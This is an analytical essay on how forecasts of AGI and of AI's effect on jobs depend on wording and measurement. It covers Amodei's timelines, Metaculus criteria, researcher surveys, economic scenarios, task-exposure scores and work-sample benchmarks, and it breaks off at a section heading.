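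The date is harder to pin down than any of the abilities. In the essay, which Fortune (2026) covered in January, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". Nothing that happens by 2028 could contradict that. He came closer to a forecast when he gave "a very strong chance" that it would arrive in the next few years, but he specified neither a probability nor a date. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "a year or two longer". (The scaling laws are the observation that AI improves predictably as developers add computing power.) Counting two years from each essay moves the deadline from January 2028 to June 2028. The forecast can't be judged if each essay restarts the deadline, and even if a deadline passed, someone could still argue that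 the scaling laws had stopped holding.

The rewritten threshold below needs some rules that apply to every question. "The system" means one version of a model together with the memory and tools that its developer supplies, and the developer must enter the same version for every question. Testing ends on 31 January 2028. Specialists with no financial stake in AI judge the work by majority vote, without knowing who or what produced it. If nobody runs a test in time, the answer is "untested", not "no". The numbers are illustrative and are not Amodei's.

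1. **Intelligence.** The system and winners of each field's leading prize work on 20 new problems in biology, programming, maths, engineering and writing. Do judges prefer the system's work more than half the time in at least three of the five fields?
2. **Remote work.** Organisers draw 200 tasks at random from remote jobs that employers advertised in 2025. Does the system beat the best of ten leading professionals on at least 180?
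3. **Autonomy.** Organisers choose 100 projects that each took a professional 40 to 120 hours in 2025. Does the system complete at least 80 for no more than the professional's fee, if clients answer up to five questions per project and give no other help?
4. **Physical control.** In a laboratory that is new to it, does the system complete at least 16 of 20 standard experiments, with technicians doing nothing except restocking supplies?
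5. **Scale and speed.** Do an auditor's figures show that the computers that trained the system can run two million copies at once, each finishing the projects in question 3 at least ten times as fast as the professionals did?
6. **Cooperation.** Organisers choose ten projects that each occupied 50 people for three months. Do teams of copies complete at least eight, under the same limits on cost and help?

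Amodei's definition requires all the properties at once, so a forecaster also needs to estimate the probability that all six answers are "yes". If each has an 80 percent chance of being "yes", the combined chance is 26 percent (0.8^6) if the answers are independent and 80 percent if they always agree. The real figure is probably in between, since better models tend to improve at many things together. A forecaster who is confident about each property may therefore still have no good reason to expect powerful AI by the deadline.

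Question 3 is the most relevant to employment, and it shows how arbitrary a pass mark can be. A system that completes 64 projects would pass at a threshold of 50 but fail at 80. It is better to forecast the number of completed projects and report whether the system passed as a secondary result, because a score of 64 is informative even to people who disagree about the pass mark.

The rewriting also has drawbacks. Prize winners may not want to spend time competing with a model, so question 1 could easily end as "untested". Amodei could also fairly object that a test of 20 problems per field isn't what he meant. Both sides should settle that before the test, because afterwards the losing side will probably object to the wording.

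### Metaculus's criteria for AGI

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has been running questions of this sort for years. Its main AGI question comes from Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* A copy from March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* gives the criteria. A single unified software system must be able to:

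- pass a two-hour Turing test, using text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to unmask it;
- assemble a detailed model car, specifically a 1:8 scale Ferrari from about 2021 or its equivalent, from instructions that a person could read;
- average at least 90 percent on a large set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled;
- solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with only its first answer to each counting.

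These thresholds are far better than "AGI 2027", because people with opposite views about AI could agree on whether most of them had been met. They are still proxies, and a system could meet each one without having the ability it is supposed to indicate.

The Turing test criterion requires the system to pass "reliably" but accepts a single demonstration. A system with a 10 percent chance of fooling the judges has a 65 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The car criterion also accepts one demonstration, so a robot that has practised on very similar kits might succeed and still be useless in a kitchen. The academic questions have been public since 2020, so the answers may be in a model's training data. Even if they are not, a system that can work out 87 percent of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will average just over 90 percent.

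The list's greatest weakness is that none of its tests takes very long. A bookkeeper's job involves remembering last month's problems and following them up. An AI could pass a two-hour conversation test, assemble a kit and answer two sets of short questions without being able to do that.

The criteria can also delay a "yes" until long after AI has the ability in question. A system that could do all the world's office work would not qualify if it could not control a robot well enough to build the car. In the Turing test, a judge can identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something dangerous and getting a polite refusal. To pass, someone would have to build a system that will pretend to be human, and the companies with the best models may not want to.

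The pass mark in a Turing test is also a choice. Another Metaculus question, on a "long, informed, adversarial" test, requires at least half the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five human participants, half the judges need only rate the AI as more human than one of them. In October 2025, forecasters expected an AI to pass in May 2029, according to Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021).

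Metaculus's easier question, on "weakly general" AI, has four criteria: a simpler Turing test, of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize contest; the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what pronouns refer to; a good score on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam; and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February 2026 count by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School. By his count, GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test criterion, GPT-3 the Winograd criterion and GPT-4 the SAT criterion, leaving only the game.

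Mollick's results cover three of the four criteria, but they came from three different models, and the question requires one system to meet all four. The Decoder makes the same point about the rules, and adds that the player must explore all 24 rooms of the game. A more capable later model might well meet all four criteria, but someone would have to run the tests on it. The SAT criterion is especially hard to judge because it allows no more than nine SAT exams in the system's training data. Modern models train on so much of the internet that most have probably seen more, and only their developers could check.

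The Loebner Prize held its last contest in 2019. In September 2021, Metaculus opened a separate question about when the prize would award its silver medal, and resolved it as "Ambiguous" within five weeks. The main "weakly general" question can still be resolved because it requires only that a system pass a test *of the type* that would have won the medal.

The forecasts for both questions have moved a lot. For weakly general AI, the crowd's estimate was 2050 in early 2020, later October 2042, and about a year after that, January 2026. By October 2025 the estimate had moved later, to August 2027, and January 2026 passed without a qualifying system. For Barnett's harder question, the estimate was October 2033 in October 2025 and September 2032 in March 2026. The latest available reading from Metaculus, taken in June 2026 before the release of GPT-6 Astra, is February 2033, and the middle half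 of the forecast runs from March 2029 to June 2041.

These dates are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many forecasters answered the question as written. Some may have read the rules about the model Ferrari, while others may have given their date for AGI in whatever sense they prefer. On the prediction market Manifold, the question *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76 percent, though only seven people had traded on it. It resolves on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, which brings back the vagueness that the four criteria were supposed to remove.

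### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The best evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents forecast a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, by 2047. For full automation of labour, which covers every occupation, the equivalent date was 2116, 69 years later.

The forecasts put full automation of labour later than high-level machine intelligence, but if occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. A coherent forecaster would therefore give full automation the same year or an earlier one. The 10 percent dates, 2027 for high-level machine intelligence and 2037 for full automation, are only ten years apart, so most of the 69-year gap comes from how slowly the forecast probability of full automation rises after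 that.

The gap also appeared in earlier versions of the survey. It was about 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, when the medians were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Between 2022 and 2023 the estimate for tasks moved 13 years earlier, which attracted a lot of attention as a sign of how quickly opinion was changing. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the estimate by more than five times as much.

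Both questions concerned feasibility, so adoption doesn't explain the gap well. Grace and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, but they identify two other differences between the questions.

One difference between the questions is that only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Someone who fears war or a ban on AI research would therefore give a later date for occupations. This could explain some of the gap, but respondents would have to be very pessimistic for it to explain all of it. If the chance of full automation by 2116 is 85 percent without disruption, respondents would have to put the chance of a disruption that prevents it at about 41 percent to bring the overall chance down to 50 percent (0.59 × 0.85 ≈ 0.50).

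The other possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when AI could take over several occupations, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, and named one that they thought would be among the last. Someone who has just imagined a robot surgeon or priest is likely to think of more obstacles than someone who reads "every task" and pictures work on a computer. This seems the more plausible of the two explanations, though an experiment that varied only the order would be needed to confirm it.

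A forecaster shouldn't quote 2047 as the date by which AI researchers expect machines to be able to do all jobs, because the same survey puts that date at 2116. There is no good reason to prefer 2116 either, since respondents who believed it should have given a date later than 2047 for tasks. The survey shows that most respondents had no settled view about machines that can do everything, so the wording of the question strongly influenced their answers.

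The LEAP panel answered a similar question in April and May 2026. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that most experts expected AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050. That is three years later than Grace's figure for tasks, even though AI had improved enormously between the two surveys and LEAP's definition is easier to meet in that it leaves out physical work and lets AI cost five times as much as people. However, LEAP's definition also requires AI to beat the top tenth of experts, which makes it harder to meet, and the panel is made up of different people. LEAP also asked when more than half of its panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be years after a system first meets the definition. Comparing the two medians is therefore almost no help in judging whether experts have become more or less optimistic.

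### Three scenarios for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* avoids the difficulty of defining AGI by asking respondents about three scenarios for what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the economy with and without assuming a particular scenario.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
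| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student | Autonomous laboratories speed up work on solar cells, with human assistants | Research that took years takes months or even days |
| Freelance software | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than every human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only ordinary editing | Prize-winning novels, and the contracts to sell them |
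| Business | Resolves most customer complaints | Manages operational projects over several days | Runs a company like a highly competent chief executive |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do so in any American home as fast as most people | Do housework and repairs in any home in the world |

The scenarios describe capability and leave adoption to the respondents' economic forecasts. They specify several things that "AGI 2027" leaves open, including cost, reliability, date and human comparison group. They are much less precise about how to combine the rows.

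Respondents are asked to imagine a panel of AI experts, economists and policy specialists judging the scenarios at the end of 2030. Each panelist picks the scenario that best matches the world, and the one with the most votes wins. This avoids a problem with the Metaculus criteria, under which one unimportant failure can block a "yes". But a scenario can win without a majority. If 40 of 100 panelists choose moderate, 35 rapid and 25 slow, moderate wins, although 60 panelists thought another scenario was a better match.

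Uneven progress makes such a split quite likely. AI might write software at the rapid level while robots remain at the slow level. An economist on the panel might give most weight to software because it affects more industries, while a roboticist might give most weight to robots. The moderate scenario could then win because it is in the middle. The survey doesn't specify the panel's size or members, so a forecaster has to predict how the panelists will weigh different abilities as well as what AI will be able to do.

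People could easily mistake this question for one about vote shares. The survey told respondents that an earlier group of experts had estimated that about 30 percent of panelists would choose the slow scenario, 48 percent the moderate and 22 percent the rapid. Anyone sure of that split should have given moderate a 100 percent probability, since it would be certain to win. Economists gave it an average of 47.4 percent, very close to the 48 percent vote share they had just read about. That may be a coincidence, as their other two figures differed from the earlier group's by eight or nine points.

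On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, were a little more sceptical, giving 45.0 percent to slow and 12.6 percent to rapid. The general public gave the rapid scenario the highest probability of the three groups, at 18.1 percent. Forecasts varied much more between individuals than between groups. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario less than 17 percent, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent.

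#### Who answered

Besides the 69 economists, the final sample had 27 AI experts from industry and 25 from policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers paid participants, but the survey took eight hours on average, which put people off. Of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, only 147 (3 percent) completed it, and some of those turned out not to meet the entry requirements.

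Among the economists who responded, 43 worked on growth and technological change, 24 worked on the economics of AI, and only two came from the group the researchers had recruited for being well known. The respondents were younger and more often European than the economists invited. The researchers gave more weight to under-represented groups to correct for location and experience, but this made little difference. They could not correct for how interested in the topic or how busy people were.

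*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), by a superforecaster who took part, raises the problem of self-selection among the AI experts. The researchers sent about 2,200 invitations to people in the AI industry, and 30 completed the survey. The employees who had seen the least impact from AI may have been the most willing to spend a working day on the survey. That is speculation, but it would help explain why the AI experts' forecasts were so close to the economists'.

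#### What economists expect with and without rapid progress

The table gives the economists' median forecasts. The growth figures are annual averages over five years, and the participation figures are for the start of 2030 and 2050.

| Measure | Recent level | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
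| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | About 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

In the rapid scenario, TFP growth roughly doubles from its recent level by 2030, a greater acceleration than the computer boom brought. That is still well short of the increase Brynjolfsson and colleagues require for transformative AI. Under rapid progress, AI experts expected higher growth by 2050, at 5.3 percent a year, and superforecasters expected 4.0 percent. Economists also expected unemployment of only 6 percent in both 2030 and 2050 under rapid progress. They seem to think that most people who lose work to AI will stop looking for jobs, and the unemployment rate doesn't count people who aren't looking.

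In the 2030 forecasts, the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth figures run from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030. An AI that reached the rapid level in mid-2030 would make the scenario true without affecting the growth figure. Respondents also began answering in October 2025, when most of the first of those five years was over. The economists' 3.3 percent is therefore a forecast for the years leading up to very capable AI, and is little guide to what such AI would do once it arrived.

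The researchers, not the economists, estimated that AI would be responsible for about half of the fall in participation by 2050. They compared the rapid forecast for 2050, 55.0 percent, with the slow one, 59.2 percent. The rapid forecast is 7.0 points below the February 2026 level of 62 percent, and the 4.2-point difference between the scenarios is 60 percent of that fall. For about 270 million adults, 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which the researchers rounded down to 10 million. The calculation may understate AI's effect because it assumes that AI has none in the slow scenario, even though AI handles half of all day-long software jobs in that scenario.

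#### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

A simple calculation shows why the economists' overall forecasts are so close to the historical trend. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 in the moderate one and 3.3 in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent

The superforecaster who wrote about the survey was far more confident in AI, and gave the scenarios probabilities of 3, 48 and 49 percent in a parallel LEAP survey. Putting those probabilities into the same formula raises expected growth only to 2.9 percent. Even if every economist in the sample came to believe that rapid progress was as likely as not, their growth forecasts would barely change.

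The researchers' own analysis supports this. About 79 percent of the total variation in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 came from individual economists' uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, and another 16 percent came from disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario. Disagreement about which scenario would happen contributed only 0.3 percent. At least for these respondents and dates, the results contradict the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that people who disagree about AI's economic effects really disagree about how good AI will become.

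Some of this result may come from the wording. Each scenario covers a wide range of AI systems, so two economists who both assumed the "rapid" scenario could have had different systems in mind, and their disagreement about AI would look like a disagreement about economics. The researchers thought this effect was small because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same direction, with faster progress in thinking than in robotics.

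Their defence is convincing for 2030 but weaker for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030. One respondent might assume that progress then halts, and another that it continues for two more decades. The superforecaster expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s in both the moderate and the rapid scenarios, so the choice between them changed the date by only a couple of years. This forecaster predicted growth of 32 percent a year between 2030 and 2050, which would make the economy more than 250 times larger, compared with 1.6 times larger at 2.5 percent a year.

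Most economists would call the higher figure absurd, and two centuries of growth statistics support them. But the survey included no question about what AI would be able to do by 2040, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from economics and how much from different assumptions about AI.

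## Rating which tasks AI could do

The Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios describe AI through a few examples, such as unloading a dishwasher or running a company. A panel can vote on those examples, but nobody can use them to work out which jobs AI will affect. Researchers mostly do that with exposure scores, like the bookkeeper's 50 and 55 percent. The ratings in that example were assumptions, but for a real score, people or an AI model have to rate every task before anyone can weight and add up the ratings, and the rating is the hardest part to get right.

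### From whole occupations to tasks

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the best-known early study, rated whole occupations and estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and asked whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could perform the tasks, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

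An algorithm then extended these labels to 702 occupations. Its inputs were nine O*NET variables for things that were hard for computers, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. It learned which combinations went with a label of 1, and gave every occupation a probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 70 percent as high risk. They tested the algorithm by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. It did this well, but that shows only that the labels were consistent. If the researchers had consistently overestimated what machines could do, the algorithm would still have passed the test, and its probabilities would have been too high.

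Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different things. They started from Frey and Osborne's ratings but applied them to a survey of the tasks individual workers perform. The estimated share of US jobs at high risk fell from 47 percent to 9 percent.

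The 70 percent threshold accounts for much of this drop. Suppose an occupation has an average automation probability of 72 percent. A researcher who rates the occupation as a whole puts every worker in it at high risk. But perhaps a fifth of the workers do only routine work and have a probability of 90 percent, while the rest also deal with customers and have a probability of 67.5 percent. The average is still 72 percent, but only a fifth of the workers are above the threshold, so the estimate falls by four-fifths even though the assumptions about what machines can do haven't changed.

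In *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) linked ten common applications of AI to 52 human abilities in O*NET. They scored each occupation by how much it relies on the abilities that AI can assist or replace. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the links came from a survey of 2,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each application, 200 respondents considered whether it could be used for each ability.

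Felten and his co-authors standardised the scores so that the average occupation gets 0 and a score of 1 means one standard deviation above average. The standardised scores work well for ranking occupations, but they don't measure how much of anyone's work AI could do, and they would hardly change if AI improved equally at everything. A forecaster therefore can't use them to tell whether AI has reached 90 percent of 2025's roles.

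### The rubric in "GPTs are GPTs"

Most current research uses a task rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. Human raters and GPT-4 separately applied versions of the rubric to O*NET's tasks and work activities. Both based their ratings on a hypothetical worker of average expertise with access to OpenAI's most powerful language model, which could take in about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year unless the worker supplied it.

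| Rating | Rule | Example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model can't cut the time by at least half at equal quality, or the task needs a lot of human interaction | Inspectors repairing faulty products |
| E1, direct exposure | The model alone can cut the time by at least half at equal quality | Computer scientists applying theory to create new technology |
| E2, exposure with added software | The model alone may not be enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would cut the time by at least half | Allergists prescribing medication |

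Raters labeled tasks that need image capabilities as E3, and the researchers then merged E3 with E2. "Equal quality" means that whoever receives the work "would not notice or care" that a language model helped.

A task that takes an hour therefore counts as exposed if AI cuts it to 30 minutes, but not if AI cuts it to 35. Eloundou and colleagues call the threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it partly because raters could understand it easily. A task can also count as exposed when it still needs a person. In the allergist example, prescribing is rated E2 even though, according to the accompanying explanation, a person must make the final decision.

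Three measures turn the ratings into a score. α (alpha) counts only directly exposed tasks, β (beta) also counts tasks that need extra software, at half weight, and ζ (zeta) counts both kinds fully. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks of equal weight, of which 3 are directly exposed, 8 are exposed with added software and 9 are not exposed. Its score is 15% under α, 35% under β and 55% under ζ. The last column of the table shows how much the choice of measure matters nationally, using figures from *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), which applied each weighting to GPT-4's 2023 ratings.

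| Formula | Calculation | Score | US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = E1 | 3 ÷ 20 | 0.15 | 5.5 million |
| β = E1 + 0.5 × E2 | (3 + 4) ÷ 20 | 0.35 | 36.2 million |
| ζ = E1 + E2 | (3 + 8) ÷ 20 | 0.55 | 74.1 million |

The number of highly exposed workers varies more than thirteenfold across α, β and ζ, even though all three use the same task ratings. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle how much credit to give for software that doesn't exist yet. Most studies use β, but it is the hardest of the three to interpret. A β of 0.35 isn't necessarily the share of tasks that AI can speed up, now or eventually, although an occupation with 7 of its 20 tasks directly exposed and no others exposed would also get that score. Forecasters would do better to report α and ζ, which both have a plain meaning.

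The scores also depend on how tasks are weighted. O*NET divides an occupation's tasks into core and supplemental ones, and Eloundou and colleagues usually give core tasks twice the weight. Suppose that 12 of the 20 tasks are core, including all 8 that need added software, and that the 3 directly exposed tasks are supplemental. The total weight is then 32, so α falls to 3 ÷ 32, or 0.09, and ζ rises to 19 ÷ 32, or 0.59.

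### Exposure is not job loss

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80 percent of US workers are in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and that 19 percent are in occupations with at least half exposed. Exposed tasks include those where AI would only help a worker, and the researchers did not forecast that AI would eliminate 19 percent of jobs. The second figure is easy to misread that way, and readers had already made the same mistake with the 47 percent figure, although Frey and Osborne had written that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated".

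As with the bookkeepers, the number of jobs also depends on demand, which does not affect the exposure score. Suppose each task in the 20-task occupation takes two hours of a 40-hour week, and AI halves the time for all 11 exposed tasks. The same output now takes 29 hours, so employment falls unless customers want about 38 percent more.

### How far raters agree

In 2023, human raters and GPT-4 agreed 80.8 percent of the time on whether a task was directly exposed. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because each group gave this rating to only about 15 percent of tasks. Two raters who each picked 15 percent of tasks at random would agree about 75 percent of the time, mostly on tasks that neither had picked. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22 for direct exposure but 0.65 for ζ, so they agreed much more about which tasks AI might eventually speed up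 than about which ones it could speed up already.

The human ratings were also an imperfect benchmark. Many of the raters had reviewed language models' output for OpenAI, but as a group they knew little about most of the occupations, and they often rated an activity without knowing which occupation it belonged to.

Ratings from newer models differ even more. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57 percent. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model rated 3 percent of occupations as high risk and another rated 51 percent that way. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists 10 percent exposed,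 GPT-5 just over 50 percent and Claude 80 percent.

The models do agree about whether a task's physical demands rule AI out. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three newer models rate O*NET tasks with a different rubric, and each pair agreed on this for about 94 percent of tasks. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yin and her co-authors found the largest disagreements in supervisory jobs and in jobs that mix mental and physical work, so a low score is more reliable for a roofer than for a warehouse supervisor.

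#### Old ratings and new AI

Researchers still use the 2023 ratings, but those ratings describe AI that is long out of date. Raters had to treat looking up current facts online as added software, and ordinary chatbots now do it. Updating the ratings is hard because, if a researcher gives the old rubric to a new model, the scores may change only because the new model rates more generously. If the researcher also rewrites the rubric, it becomes even harder to tell whether the scores changed because AI improved or because the rating method changed.

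Mouchel and colleagues had seven open-weight models rate 18,796 pairs of tasks and occupations for exposure to a 2026 AI system that can browse the web and use office software. In the main version, the models also received news and research about AI and information about the workplace, and had to split each task into parts and identify which took the most time. Six of the seven found more direct exposure than GPT-4 had in 2023. But they put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the categories that need added software or image capabilities, compared with GPT-4's 41 percent. The average task score fell from 0.35 to 0.31, even though AI had improved greatly.

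The fall came from the extra material and instructions. When the same seven models used the new rubric without them, the average score was 0.47, a third higher than in 2023. Someone could therefore claim that exposure had either risen or fallen since 2023, depending on which version they cited.

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, isolate progress better by splitting each task into subtasks once, then having the same three models rate them four times, each time with a description of more capable AI. The raters and subtasks stay the same, so a higher score has to come from the description. The score could still be wrong if the models misjudge what such an AI could do. Yin and her co-authors also point out that asking AI models about AI's abilities is circular.

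### Whether scores predict use or job change

People use AI mostly for the tasks that raters called exposed, as we would expect if the ratings are accurate. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* reports that 97 percent of the tasks it observed people using Claude, its model, to do were rated in 2023 as exposed, either directly or with added software. Only about 56 percent of all tasks had such a rating, so the ratings are good at identifying tasks for which people don't use AI.

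The 2023 ratings are much worse at ranking the remaining tasks. Mouchel and colleagues calculated the chance that a task with recorded Claude use had a higher 2023 score than a task without it, counting ties as half. This was 77 percent for all tasks, but only 54 percent among the tasks that GPT-4 had rated as exposed, barely better than chance. The 77 percent figure is also inflated, because the measure of use counts a task only if its 2023 rating was high enough. Averaging the seven newer models' ratings raised the 54 percent figure to between 64 and 67 percent. Some of the remaining error must come from adoption. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills, which GPT-4 rated as directly exposed but Anthropic hadn't seen Claude do.

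Predicting changes in employment is harder still, partly because the indices measure different things. Frey and Osborne found that low-paid occupations were most at risk, whereas Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations were generally more exposed. Both could be right, because Frey and Osborne considered robots and driverless vehicles as well as software, while Eloundou and colleagues considered language models, which can't do physical work such as stacking shelves. Lund and colleagues report that Frank and others found weak, and sometimes negative, correlations between exposure indices. No single index predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of five explained about 30 percent of the differences between occupations.

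Studies of employment after ChatGPT's release share these problems. When Yin and her co-authors changed only the model that rated the tasks, their estimate of AI's effect on county employment went from significantly negative to slightly positive and statistically insignificant. Timing is another problem. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that these jobs began to deteriorate too early for ChatGPT to have been the original cause.

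### OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework

OpenAI now argues that exposure is too crude a measure to show which jobs AI will disrupt first. Its report *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) also considers whether a person must remain in the job and whether demand will grow if AI makes the work cheaper.

A GPT-5.4 model answered both questions for each occupation. It treated a person as necessary if the job requires someone to take legal responsibility, depends on a human relationship such as teaching, or involves physical action. For demand, it estimated how much more of an occupation's output customers would buy within two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent. This gives the price elasticity of demand, which is −1.5 if customers would buy 15 percent more.

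Richmond sorted 921 occupations, covering about 148 million jobs, into four groups. The examples come from OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026). The last column shows how much each group's unemployment rate rose between early 2024 and early 2026.

| Group | Reason | Share of jobs | Examples | Rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | High exposure, little need for a person, too little extra demand | 18% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers | 0.3 points |
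| Will reorganise | High exposure, a person must remain, too little extra demand | 24% | Lawyers, teachers | 0.3 points |
| Grow with AI | High exposure, enough extra demand | 12% | Tutors, financial advisers | 0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | No clear pressure, usually because exposure is low | 46% | Electricians, roofers | 0.6 points |

The 18 percent can be misread in the same way as Eloundou's 19 percent, and Richmond warns that the groups are not forecasts of job losses. In the second group, people remain necessary but employment may still fall because each lawyer, for example, can handle more cases. Unemployment rose most in the group that should have been affected least. This doesn't support the framework, but it doesn't refute it either, since many things besides AI affect unemployment and employers may cut hiring before they dismiss anyone.

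Richmond presents data on ChatGPT use as validation. Recorded use covers 23.8 percent of working time in the high-risk group, 22.7 percent in the group expected to grow, and 6.4 percent in the group with less immediate change. The usage data therefore separate exposed occupations from unexposed ones, which the 2023 ratings could already do, but barely separate the jobs at risk from those expected to grow.

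The two new questions are a clear improvement in principle, because the number of jobs depends on the answers, but they are hard to answer. Richmond calls elasticity the least directly observed part of the framework, and the model's estimates for teachers, between −0.3 and −0.45, are much smaller in magnitude than the −0.72 that economists measured in Wisconsin. The grouping of software developers is also puzzling. Richmond lists them among the occupations whose demand responds most to price, which suggests growth, while OpenAI's announcement gives them as an example of jobs that will reorganise.

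In the 20-task occupation, the change in employment depends heavily on these estimates. AI has cut the hours per unit of output to 72.5 percent of their old level. If labour is the only cost and customers get the whole saving, the price falls by 27.5 percent. With a demand elasticity of −0.8, customers buy 22 percent more, and employment falls by 12 percent (0.725 × 1.22 = 0.88). With an elasticity of −1.5, they buy 41 percent more, and employment rises by 2 percent. But if wages are only half of the cost, the price falls by half as much, and employment falls by 13 percent even with an elasticity of −1.5.

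Richmond acknowledges that the framework leaves out much of how wages and spending elsewhere in the economy would respond. It also simplifies how tasks fit together, even though automating one task can make the remaining human ones more valuable. The need for a person can change if robots improve or customers stop minding whether they talk to a machine. The framework still measures exposure with the 2023 ratings and gives full weight to tasks that need added software.

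## Testing AI on samples of paid work

An exposure rating records what a person or an AI model thinks AI could do. Researchers can test this more directly by giving AI samples of work that clients and employers pay for, then asking judges whether the results are good enough. Three prominent tests of this kind are the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. The best scores in February 2026 were 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index, 30 percent on APEX-Agents and 74 percent on GDPval, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham's (2026) review of the three tests for Epoch AI.

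### Designing the test

A test designer can use finished projects or have experts invent tasks. Finished projects had a real client and a real price, but the test can include only work that someone is free to sell. Experts can invent tasks for any occupation, but they may leave out the messy details of real work or favour tasks that are hard for AI. Suppose AI can do 60 of 100 typical tasks. If the designer drops 30 of those 60 to make the test harder, AI passes 30 of the remaining 70, and its score falls from 60 to 43 percent.

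The designer also decides how complete the instructions are. A test might supply every receipt needed for a shop's accounts, whereas a real bookkeeper would have to notice that March's receipts were missing and ask for them.

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so some designers have an AI model grade the work using a rubric, a checklist of what the work must contain. Scores also depend on what counts as a pass. If a consultant and an AI both write acceptable market reports but judges always prefer the consultant's, the AI scores 100 percent when the test is whether a client would accept its work, and zero when the test is whether judges prefer it. If both reports were useless but the AI's was slightly better, those scores would be reversed.

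| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Finished freelance projects | Tasks that experts devised | Tasks that experts devised and made harder for AI |
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Content | Mostly visual and audio work | Mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
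| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well |
| Grader | People | Experts in the field | An AI model with a rubric |
| Pass mark | As good as the professional's, and acceptable to a client | Preferred to the expert's, or tied | Correct on the facts in the rubric |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

### The Remote Labor Index

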